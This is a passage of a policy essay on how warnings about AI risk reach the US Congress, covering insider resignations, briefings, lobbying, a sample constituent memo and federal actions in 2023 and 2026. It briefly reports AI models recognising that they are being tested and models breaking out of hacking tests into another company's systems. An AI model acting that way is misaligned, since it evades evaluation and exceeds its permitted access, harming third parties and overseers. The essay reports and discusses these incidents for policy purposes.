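He did have direct experience of models recognising that someone is testing them, which he said had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A committee could follow this up by asking Anthropic for its records. The claim about extinction, which attracted the 115 million views, was a report of what his colleagues believe. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that they believe it, but their agreement is also opinion rather than observation.

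Others doubted the man or his story, including the senior Democrat who distrusts extreme predictions. The conservative website Townhall said the story had become "a lot more complicated" (Bolt, 2026, *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*).

### What a sacrifice proves

Anthropic employees have to stay six months before they own their shares. Coxon left after four and got none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills.

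A warning is harder to dismiss as marketing when the person giving it stands to lose money. Suppose a staffer thinks a salesman would call his product safe 95 percent of the time if it were safe and 90 percent of the time if it weren't. The salesman's claim is then almost no evidence of safety. But suppose an employee who stands to lose money would warn of a danger 20 percent of the time if it were real and only 2 percent of the time if it weren't. That warning is ten times as likely if the danger is real, so it should change the staffer's mind a good deal.

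Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found something similar in a 1966 psychology experiment. They had people read arguments about the power of prosecutors and courts, attributed either to a prosecutor or to a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone that prosecutors should have less power, but was very persuasive when he argued that they should have more.

However, a sacrifice is evidence of sincerity, and sincere people can be wrong. AI companies employ thousands of people. If even one in a thousand would resign over a danger that wasn't real, Congress should expect to hear from such a person eventually, and that person will probably get television coverage. It is also unclear how much Coxon sacrificed. He gave up shares he did not yet own, and he still holds shares in OpenAI. Those could become more valuable if people come to see AI as enormously powerful,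 although the pause he suggested would probably lower their value.

#### Why earlier insiders got less attention

Daniel Kokotajlo risked more personally but caused less of a stir, which suggests that personal sacrifice is not the main reason a warning gets attention. He worked on forecasting at OpenAI and left in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and expected to lose shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI later withdrew its threat to take them.

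A Senate subcommittee held a hearing for the insiders of that period in September 2024, but the interest in Congress came mostly from senators who already followed AI closely.

Several things had changed by September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, so recent events supported a warning about loss of control. Within a day, Coxon's colleagues confirmed what he wrote, under their own names and while still employed. In contrast, when 13 current and former AI company employees published an open letter in June 2024, the current OpenAI staff among them signed anonymously. Mills suggests that money mattered too, because researchers who had previously resigned over safety presumably already owned their shares when they left. Kokotajlo's case is a reason to doubt that money was decisive.

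Irwin found Congress quiet four days before the resignation, so the incidents alone had not been enough to prompt a response. The resignation might not have been enough by itself either, but Coxon perhaps gave members a person to respond to when they already had reasons to worry. Congress may now be listening to earlier insiders as well. On 30 September Kokotajlo told Senator Josh Hawley's subcommittee that he saw about a 50 percent chance of AI companies automating their own research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

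Current employees still take a risk when they speak. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three people in October, one of whom believed it was because they had put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. That is one side's account, but other employees will have noticed it.

### Three experts at the Capitol

The day after Coxon's post, Sanders wrote to his fellow senators that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions" about AI, and cited the post. He invited them to a private briefing from 4 to 5 p.m. on 16 September, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The three speakers he announced had quite different kinds of authority.

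**Geoffrey Hinton** is a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible. He left Google in 2023 and began speaking publicly about the technology's dangers, as CBS News reported in *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google*. He no longer has an employer to promote, but he has also lost his inside view of a company's work.

**Max Tegmark** is a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Journalists often mention only his academic role. For example, a Fox Business headline called him an "MIT professor".

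**Ajeya Cotra** was the only one of the three who could tell senators about the Hugging Face attack from having investigated it.

Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, called the event bipartisan. Both parties were invited, but that doesn't establish how many Republicans came. Hinton attended. As he left, he said that Congress had perhaps a year to set limits, according to Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a report for HuffPost Greece. Tegmark, who isn't a neutral judge of his own briefing, said afterwards that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington and that he wanted an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines, according to Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*.

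According to an AI-generated summary above the HuffPost story, Hinton proposed a law requiring off switches in advanced models, and the Republican senator Rand Paul objected out of concern for innovation. If this happened in the room, at least one sceptical Republican took part, but an AI-generated summary is too weak a source to say so with confidence.

A closed briefing lets senators ask basic questions without embarrassment, but it leaves no transcript for outsiders to check. The companies' closed briefings don't leave one either.

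A scientist's standing can also change quickly. Within a month of the briefing, Hinton called Trump a "corrupt, senile felon" in an interview, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* (2026). A Republican staffer who quotes Hinton in a memo may now have to defend him before discussing AI, and might prefer to cite someone else, even though the remark has no bearing on Hinton's expertise in neural networks.

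### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

The day before the Senate briefing, Sanders spoke at the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, which Tegmark's institute had organised. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump and a leading voice of the populist right, spoke after him. Sanders said that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie", and Bannon said that Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

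When Bannon and progressives give similar warnings about AI, their agreement is a useful signal that the concern is not merely partisan. A conservative who hears the warning only from progressives may take it for one more argument for regulation, but that is less plausible when Bannon says much the same.

But the two men are unusual within their own camps. Both have long attacked large corporations and the very rich, so they could agree about technology companies without having weighed the evidence on AI. Neither leads a party in Congress, and Bannon holds no office.

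Sanders and Bannon also wanted nearly opposite policies toward China. Sanders called for a treaty with Beijing to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before working on domestic rules (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). A senator could share both men's alarm and still not know which policy to support. Sanders also called Trump's "ignorance" about AI "truly embarrassing", which probably didn't help persuade Republicans who were otherwise open to his concerns.

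### Parents

On 16 September 2025, Hawley chaired a hearing on chatbots and children. Matthew Raine testified about his son Adam, who died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Megan Garcia testified about her son Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide at 14 after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. An anonymous mother from Texas described her son's self-harm.

These witnesses didn't need technical credentials, because they were describing their own families and records of the chatbot conversations survived. A senator would also find it hard to accuse a grieving parent of speaking for a company's financial benefit.

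The parents' interests were still relevant because the families had sued the companies, and a lawsuit gives both sides reasons to present the facts selectively. OpenAI has denied in court that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Treating the parents' testimony as a legal tactic would be unkind, but a committee can sympathise with them and still ask for the full transcripts.

Parents also cannot tell a committee how many other children are at risk. Two other witnesses on Hawley's panel, Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association and Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which tests products for children, could say more about that. But the parents made the harm vivid, and their presence probably drew more cameras than the two experts would have drawn alone.

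Nobody can testify in this way about extinction. The closest substitute is an incident with a victim, such as Hugging Face, or a frightened insider, which may be partly why Coxon attracted so much attention.

### Who gets the meeting

Policymakers can believe only the people they hear from, and industry can afford to send far more people. Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours strict regulation, counted more than 3,400 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, over twice as many as the year before and more than six for every member of Congress. The figure is now three years old, and it is a poor measure of how much time lobbyists spend on AI because it includes anyone who reported AI among their subjects, even if a client cared mainly about hospitals or copyright.

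Professional contacts can also help groups influence a bill before constituents can read it or comment on it. In early September, AI companies and advocacy groups were giving congressional staff feedback on an unpublished AI safety bill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Even groups with tiny budgets compared with Meta's can become useful to an office by reading drafts and answering staffers' questions.

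Campaign donations also help people get access to policymakers. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, who lived in the district and had donated to campaigns. The organisation told about a third of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Members of Congress and their senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors.

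Because the assignment was random, the word "donor" caused the difference. The experiment measured who attended the meeting, not whether the visitors changed anyone's mind. The donors were also ordinary local people, whereas AI companies and investors now fund super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. In his speech at the assembly, Sanders asked the chief executives to stop funding them. If a modest donation gets someone a better meeting, funding a super PAC presumably gets one at least as good, but no experiment has tested this.

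Constituents without money compete with roughly 400 other messages a day in an average office. In surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, more than 90 percent of staffers said a visit from a constituent would have some influence on an undecided member. That figure is probably too high, because few staffers would admit that constituents have no influence. *Limits of Lobbying* also gives some reason to doubt it, since the passionate citizen did worse there than the nonpartisan staffer. A constituent's visit may be good evidence that voters care about AI but weak evidence about what AI can do. If so, constituents would do best to describe a local problem and leave the technical claims to someone who can defend them.

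### Who pays the fellows?

Fellows avoid the problem of access because they work inside the office. This is why their funding became controversial.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has long funded research on catastrophic risks from AI. Critics told Politico that the fellows were steering Congress's attention away from present harms such as bias and towards remote disasters, and towards licensing rules that would protect the leading companies. Open Philanthropy had given $30 million to one of those companies, OpenAI, in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in another, Anthropic.

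Horizon replied that it was independent, that it did not exist to promote particular policies, and that it did not direct fellows' work once they were in an office. Open Philanthropy also stressed that Horizon was a separate organisation.

Two months later Politico reported that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed AI specialists in Senate offices as fellows, with money from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. These companies have a direct financial stake in the bills, so anyone who objects to Horizon's fellows because of who pays them should object at least as strongly to the association's. Anyone who defends the association's fellows for their expertise should accept the same defence for Horizon's.

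A fellow paid by an outside funder still answers to the member of Congress, who can ignore bad advice, and small offices that refused all outside help would depend even more on lobbyists. But a funder can have influence without giving orders, by paying for a program that attracts people who already share its worries. A busy member may then never hear from a specialist with different ones. Counting fellows isn't enough to tell how much this matters. A researcher would have to compare what similar offices did with and without a fellow, which is hard because offices that ask for an AI fellow are already more interested in AI than the rest.

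The dispute also made "doomer" a common insult for anyone who takes catastrophic risk seriously. In August 2025, Sacks said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The label lumps together people who want a ban on superintelligence, people who want government testing, and fellows who may have no settled view. Listeners can also use it to dismiss a claim without examining it, as they can use "industry shill" against people on the other side.

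Offices can do better with a few minutes' work by asking fellows and outside experts to state their funding and shareholdings at the top of a memo, then showing the memo's main technical claim to someone with a different source of funding. For a claim about a model's abilities, that could be a tester at CAISI, who isn't paid by Moskovitz or Microsoft.

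## What works in a meeting or a memo, and which mistakes lose attention?

Most people who approach Congress about AI have neither Hinton's reputation nor Coxon's story. If they get a meeting, it usually lasts about half an hour. Three advocates have published detailed accounts of how they used their meetings.

In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash (who now posts online as Orpheus) and hath discuss the 50 to 70 meetings Akash had with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. Akash worked for the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind a well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk. He mostly met legislative assistants and the more junior legislative correspondents.

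Jason Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy, which held the exhibition in the Rayburn building. In 2025 he counted 406 congressional meetings in under two years. He also wrote that the Center met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. The 406 meetings average fewer than 60 a quarter, so he probably meant a few dozen key staffers rather than someone in each of the 535 offices.

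García Martínez gave her 140 briefings for ControlAI in Britain, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person. Of the whole sample, 42 percent sat in the House of Commons, 35 percent in the House of Lords and 22 percent in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

All three met people who had agreed to a meeting and were probably more curious about AI than those who never replied. Their listeners were also polite, and Akash pointed out that no staffer was going to tell him "you wasted my time". None of the three tried a different approach on a comparable group.

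Fundraising is another reason for caution. Green-Lowe's first post asked readers for donations to keep the Center open, and the series it began, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, argues that donors should fund more advocacy. The appeal failed, and the Center closed for lack of funding, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Policy Weekly #77*. ControlAI also cites its results when raising money. The three accounts are more trustworthy about mistakes than about successes, because advocates have little reason to invent mistakes.

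### Choosing the office

Which office to contact depends on the request. García Martínez wanted signatures on a statement, so she could ask any parliamentarian. She started with those already interested in AI but found this slow, and had more success writing to everyone.

Someone promoting a bill has to be choosier about which offices to meet. A reader of Akash's account complained that it never mentioned committees or their chairs, and warned that the offices easiest to meet often have the least power. Akash agreed that committees matter, especially for a specific bill, and thought an advocate could usually narrow the likely ones to one to three in each chamber. The bill then needs a chair who likes it and a committee member who will champion it.

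About a tenth of the offices he met were thinking of introducing AI legislation or playing a large part in someone else's. He could name only about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help. An advocate who picks the wrong committee may have a friendly meeting and never learn that nobody in the room could do much. This mistake will be easy to make in January, when committee chairs change.

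### Getting the meeting

Akash sent a short email to technology staffers across Congress, introducing himself and saying he was working on a comment to a federal agency. He was impressed by how many replied, but doubted he would have got so many meetings on another subject. Staffers in 2023 were desperate for someone to explain the basics of AI. Many people now offer to explain them, so the same email would probably get fewer replies.

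Including a constituent helps in getting a meeting with a congressional office. One House scheduler called this the "number one factor" in arranging a meeting, according to Roll Call's *Report Outlines Constituent Meeting Do’s and Don’ts* (2014). A researcher from another state could bring a constituent along. The Congressional Management Foundation's *Face-to-Face with Congress* advises requesting the meeting two to four weeks ahead.

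Many advocates give up too early. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recommends following up "relentlessly", because an unanswered email may just have arrived on a busy day. She says nobody got angry and some people thanked her, though anyone she annoyed may have just kept ignoring her.

### The first two minutes

The American Historical Association (2026) tells its members to expect to meet a staffer rather than a member of Congress. Visitors should treat the meeting with the staffer as the real one.

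PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, suggests five minutes of introductions, then a ten-minute story that ends with what lawmakers can do. A staffer could therefore wait 15 minutes to learn what the visitor wants. García Martínez discovered this problem when a parliamentarian interrupted her explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions the next step earlier.

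A visitor can give their background, the subject and the request almost immediately:

> I teach computer security at the state university, and I live in your district. AI companies test how well their models can hack, and in 2026 one of those tests ended in a real break-in at another company. Would the congresswoman support requiring companies to report such break-ins?

In an old survey, AdVanced Consulting's *What Makes an Effective Advocate* (2003), many of the congressional staff who responded were put off by visitors who came only to chat. But rushing can also make a bad impression. García Martínez recalls a short meeting that was already running late when the MP offered to fetch coffee. She declined to save time, but her colleague accepted, and the MP spent five minutes in the queue. Her colleague said afterwards that people who only have time for their talking points seem to be selling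 something.

Preparation also makes a visitor stand out. The Congressional Management Foundation (2017) found that only 12 percent of congressional staff called the typical constituent "very prepared". After the foundation helped give food bank advocates 40 hours of training, 97 percent of the staff who met them agreed that they were very prepared. The foundation was judging its own course, but the training plausibly helped.

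### Explaining the problem

By May 2025 García Martínez had found that 80 to 85 percent of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. Some of their staff had a low opinion of it, and one said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. Listeners probably know more now, but terms such as "AGI", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" can still confuse them, and a busy staffer may not admit it. Plain descriptions are safer, such as "a trick that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety rules" instead of "jailbreaking".

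Lawmakers also need an explanation they can repeat to colleagues and voters. One of García Martínez's examples is "AI is grown, not built", meaning that developers train a model on data instead of writing its abilities line by line. People can repeat a short phrase accurately, but they can also leave out the uncertainty. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* says AI's creators understand "~3%" of it. That figure probably comes from a podcast in which Dario Amodei guessed, "Maybe we now like understand 3%", but the cheat sheet left out the "maybe".

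She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies must show to be safe before the public uses them. Most people follow the comparison, but the conversation can turn to bridges themselves and use up the meeting. Unspoken assumptions can be harder to deal with. One parliamentarian, for example, assumed that a company's board would stop any AI system with unacceptable risks. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm, which is likely to work better than repeating the warning.

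A staffer will eventually ask something the visitor can't answer. A biologist who bluffs about export controls gives the staffer reason to doubt what she says about biology too. The American Historical Association tells visitors to promise to find out rather than make something up, which also gives them a reason to write again.

Visitors can also lose trust by giving each party a different message, because staffers talk to one another. García Martínez had expected big differences between parties but found that a lawmaker's background, such as computer science or work on a related law, mattered more. In April 2025, Green-Lowe's Center did revise its model bill to appeal to Republicans, relying more on private auditors and less on government officials. But this was a single public text that Democrats could also read, so nobody could accuse the Center of promising different things to each side.

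### How early to raise superintelligence

The three advocates disagree most on how much to emphasise loss of control and extinction. Akash listed loss of control among other threats and rarely made it his main subject. He had expected staffers to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but few did, and he said he would probably emphasise loss of control more if he did it again. García Martínez put extinction first. Green-Lowe found that talk of banning or pausing superintelligence research led to "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while proposing mandatory security audits brought respectful interest and meetings with more senior staff.

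Part of this disagreement is about what to request. Green-Lowe's Center could speak openly about catastrophic risk, but the idea of a ban ended conversations. ControlAI's statement mentions extinction but asks only for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. García Martínez raised prohibition later, once parliamentarians knew the subject better. Offices may therefore accept an alarming reason for a policy more readily than a drastic policy.

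This reading is tentative because the countries and years differ. A ban may also be more familiar to policymakers now that Sanders and Casar have announced their bill to prohibit superintelligence.

### The request

Many staffers asked Akash whether he had draft legislation. He didn't, and he concluded that people take visitors who have a draft more seriously. Green-Lowe's Center had a model bill, and he says three offices accepted the Center's edits to their own bills, including one to keep safety officials financially independent. He would not name the offices, so outsiders can't check this. None of the bills passed.

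One of the questions Green-Lowe heard most often was what other groups thought of his policy. Most offices want to support bills that can pass, so a visitor should know who opposes the proposal and why.

Advocates can ask for much less than a new law. A member of Congress outside the relevant committee can cosponsor a bill, sign a letter or ask an agency a question. Organisations can help by endorsing a bill publicly. Green-Lowe says his Center was the only listed endorser of a 2024 bill to spend $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. He thinks that when other groups don't endorse a bill like this, Congress takes it as a sign that experts don't consider the risk important.

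A personal story can support the request if it concerns the same bill. In the Congressional Management Foundation's survey, 79 percent of staff said such a story would be helpful, but only 18 percent frequently got one. A hospital's computer manager who has spent a weekend restoring patient records after a cyberattack has a much better story than someone who says only that they are worried about AI.

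### The paper and the follow-up

Congressional staff prefer short documents. In the surveys behind *Face-to-Face with Congress*, 94 percent of House chiefs of staff found a summary of one or two pages helpful, while 18 percent said the same of a document of five pages or more. But according to Roll Call (2013), about a third of House staff found most of the papers that visitors left behind helpful, so staff seem to like the short format more than what visitors usually write in it.

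Akash started bringing a one-page handout halfway through his series of meetings and regretted not doing so sooner. The historians' guide recommends handing it over at the end of the meeting, which keeps the staffer from reading it while the visitor is talking.

After finishing his comment to the agency, Akash sent a follow-up to everyone he had met, personalizing it after especially good meetings. He thinks most of his impact came from the minority who then sent him questions, introduced colleagues or wanted to work on proposals. These responses are better signs of success than thanks because they take the staffer some effort. An advocate who hears nothing for three months after a warm meeting should assume that the office has turned to other issues, and offer it something new.

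### How good are ControlAI's results?

By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had briefed had signed its statement. A 2026 assessment that lgonza co-wrote puts the share at about 48.5 percent of those who did not already support the campaign. It reports that about three full-time staff had secured 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Its authors are not independent of ControlAI. They disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI had a chance to comment on the draft.

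They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and placed it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. That ranking depends on who is counted, because only about 46 of the 125 recruits were members of the House of Commons, or roughly 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, recruited 87 in about a year. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law recruited 412 in three and a half years, or nearly 120 a year, although it asked them only to sign a parliamentary motion. Both campaigns had better-known issues, and Friends of the Earth had a far larger staff. ControlAI began with no contacts and an unfamiliar subject, so its results are still good for three people.

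The assessment also suggests that briefings work better than mass emails. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails. By the assessment's estimate, these led directly to between five and ten signatures. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with one for every two briefings.

ControlAI's US figures measure its activity rather than support for its proposal, a global ban on superintelligence. According to lgonza, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 offices in about nine months. Andrea (2026), in a ControlAI impact report that ends with an appeal to donors, also gives 90-plus offices. ControlAI reports on its US page that it has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. None of these sources gives the number of members of Congress who support the ban. Without that number,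 we can't tell whether ControlAI's British success carries over to Congress.

### A one-page memo

This memo has an invented author but describes the real attack on Hugging Face. Its reader is a legislative assistant whose boss sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

> **Reporting AI models that break into other people's systems**
>
> **Request.** Please ask committee staff to add this to the first frontier AI bill they take up in 2027: "A developer shall notify the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within 72 hours of finding evidence that its AI model has entered another organization's computer systems without permission."
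>
> **What happened.** In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could hack, the models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible.
>
> **Why it matters here.** A county hospital in our district might take much longer to notice an intruder than a technology company like Hugging Face. An early warning would help the hospital protect patients' records.
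>
> **What we don't know.** We can't tell from one incident how often this happens. OpenAI may not have understood the first alerts, and the outside investigation was limited in scope.
>
> **Main objection.** Companies may say that reports would reveal weaknesses to attackers. The Center could keep each report confidential until the victim has fixed its systems.
>
> **Who I am.** I teach computer security at the state university and live in the district. I receive no money from AI companies.
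>
> **Sources.** I used the companies' statements of July 16 and 21 and Representative Casar's second letter to OpenAI. I can send copies.

The request comes first because the assistant may not read further, and it includes wording because staffers often ask for it. Just before printing, the author should check whether any law or pending bill already requires such reports.

Naming a bill would usually make the request clearer, but December is a bad time to do so. In August, an advocate from the Alliance for Secure AI wrote in Fortune (2026) about negotiations over the FRONTIER Act and the AI Risk Evaluation Act. Bills that have not become law expire when this Congress ends on 3 January, and members would have to reintroduce them.

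The author should also decide in advance what to give up. García Martínez compares this to construction, where it would be foolish to lose the permit by insisting on a particular windowsill. Here, the office could extend the 72-hour reporting deadline to a week without much loss, but the proposal would lose most of its value if reporting became voluntary.

The memo leaves out superintelligence because a reporting rule is worth having even if superintelligence never arrives. The author should still answer honestly if the assistant asks about it.

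### Writing to an agency instead

This memo would make a weak comment to a federal agency. Agencies ask for comments at two stages, and the first is often a request for information, when officials are collecting ideas and don't have to respond to the comments. Akash's comment answered a request of this kind about AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. The Center for AI Policy's *Jason Green-Lowe* page lists another example, the Center's March 2025 reply to the White House on what its AI Action Plan should include.

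The second stage comes when an agency proposes a binding rule. The agency must then usually consider public comments, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it must respond to the significant ones. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important objection, so a well-supported comment is harder to dismiss than an argument made to a staffer in a meeting.

If Congress passed the memo's sentence and the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry it out, officials would have to justify the rule with evidence that anyone can look up. A public comment on the rule should therefore cite published documents, not private conversations with researchers, and attach test results with each model's version, the date and the method. It could also estimate how many reports companies would file each year and what each would cost. Thousands of copies of the same letter would add little,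 because the agency doesn't decide by counting comments.

A comment must also ask for something the agency has the legal power to do. An agency can use only the powers that Congress has given it. In September 2024, for example, the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of the largest AI models to report on their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about industries important to national defence. A commenter could sensibly have suggested another question for those reports, but a proposal to forbid dangerous models would have needed a different law. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges have also decided for themselves what unclear laws mean, instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. The comment should name the section of the law that supports its proposal.

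Finally, officials need wording that they can enforce. The memo's sentence is good enough to start a negotiation in Congress, but a company's lawyer would ask what counts as "evidence", and whether a false alarm starts the 72 hours. A comment might propose this instead:

> A developer shall notify the Center within 72 hours after its security staff conclude that a model has probably entered a computer system without the owner's permission. The notice shall name the model, the system and the steps the developer has taken to stop the access.

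This excludes most false alarms, but it gives a company a reason to delay reaching a conclusion. The commenter could fix that with a second deadline, such as ten days to investigate any serious alert.

All this takes more than a page, but Akash wished his comment, which ran to more than 20 pages, had been much shorter. Officials can find what they need faster if a comment starts with a summary, answers the agency's numbered questions in order and puts the data in an appendix.

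## When has attention to AI risk led to federal action?

A good memo or comment can have no effect if the government isn't ready to act. Attention to AI risk in Washington has peaked twice, in 2023 and 2026. The executive branch acted within months both times, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law regulating frontier models.

### 2023: hearings, forums and an order

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. On 25 July the same subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks.

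Industries rarely ask Congress to license them, but in 2023 OpenAI supported licensing for AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this support as typical of the period. That September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework in which an independent body would license advanced models, but it never became law.

Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, instead held nine closed forums between September and December, including the one on doomsday scenarios. They led to a "roadmap" in May 2024, which recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence but left most questions of regulation to the committees.

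The White House acted more quickly. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden, and on 30 October he signed his executive order on AI. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. They did not need permission to release the model. Biden could require the reports under the Defense Production Act, without a vote in Congress.

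President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished turning the reporting requirement into a permanent rule. The government kept its testing institute, now called CAISI, and several bills introduced in 2026 would give it more duties.

For much of 2025, Congress debated whether to stop states from regulating AI. Senators tried to save a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws by tying it to federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Senate then voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

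### June 2026: an order, then an export control

Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Trump officials dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months, but changed their approach after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. At the start of June, Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). It also set up a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about software flaws.

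The order said it did not create a licensing system. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that Trump could not lawfully have created one without relying on an existing law, which the order did not do, or getting Congress to pass a new law.

Days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used existing law to impose export controls, which forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using one of them, Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Export-control law can restrict foreigners' access to technology even inside the United States. Anthropic presumably withdrew the models from everyone because it couldn't reliably tell which users were American. It restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare.

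The Trump administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a supply chain risk, so security fears may not fully explain the action. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, wrote that the big question was whether the administration was singling Anthropic out. A partial answer came on 26 June, when OpenAI confirmed that it too was under government pressure and would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said it did not want this to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

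### Is this licensing?

The June order did not legally require a licence, which is permission a company must have before it can sell something. In practice, though, OpenAI limited a release at the government's request. It may have been free to refuse, but it had just seen another leading developer lose access to its own market.

FAI, the think tank where Samuel Hammond works, called the result a "de facto" preapproval system in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calling the framework voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In November it was still refusing to release details, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*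 (2026).

Companies that submit a model under a secret framework may lack the published criteria, decision deadline and right of appeal that applicants for an ordinary licence have. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* therefore called the system "the worst version" of licensing, and noted that Anthropic itself thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but not in this way. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly criticised case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

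"De facto licensing" fairly describes what the companies faced in June. The right name for the current system is less clear because outsiders can't read the rules.

### Why the executive moved first

Biden could use the Defense Production Act, and Trump's Commerce Department could use export controls. These laws also limited what the two administrations could do. Export controls can keep a model away from foreign users, but they were not designed for a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it.

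Fewer people could block an executive order than a bill. A bill needs a committee's approval in each chamber, a vote on each floor, agreement on a single text and the president's signature. If each of these six steps had an independent 70 percent chance of success, the bill would have about a 12 percent chance (0.7⁶) of becoming law. An order that needed only two officials' agreement would have a 49 percent chance on the same odds. The 12 percent figure is probably too low, because a coalition that wins one vote often wins the next. But most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and neither party has that many seats.

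The evidence also mattered to officials whose job is security. A model that finds thousands of software flaws is an obvious concern for the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies, and they could take it seriously without settling whether AI might cause extinction. The Brennan Center saw the June order as a compromise between the administration's dislike of regulation and its recognition that it could not ignore such risks.

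Speed has a cost. Trump could cancel Biden's order with a signature, and the next president can do the same to his.

### The House draft and preemption

The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released as a draft on 4 June, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Companies prefer a single national rule to 50 different ones. But states had already regulated AI developers in ways Congress had not. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and starting in January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

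Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing because of its preemption. ArentFox Schiff's briefing *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers expected the draft to fail because some companies and some members of Congress opposed it.

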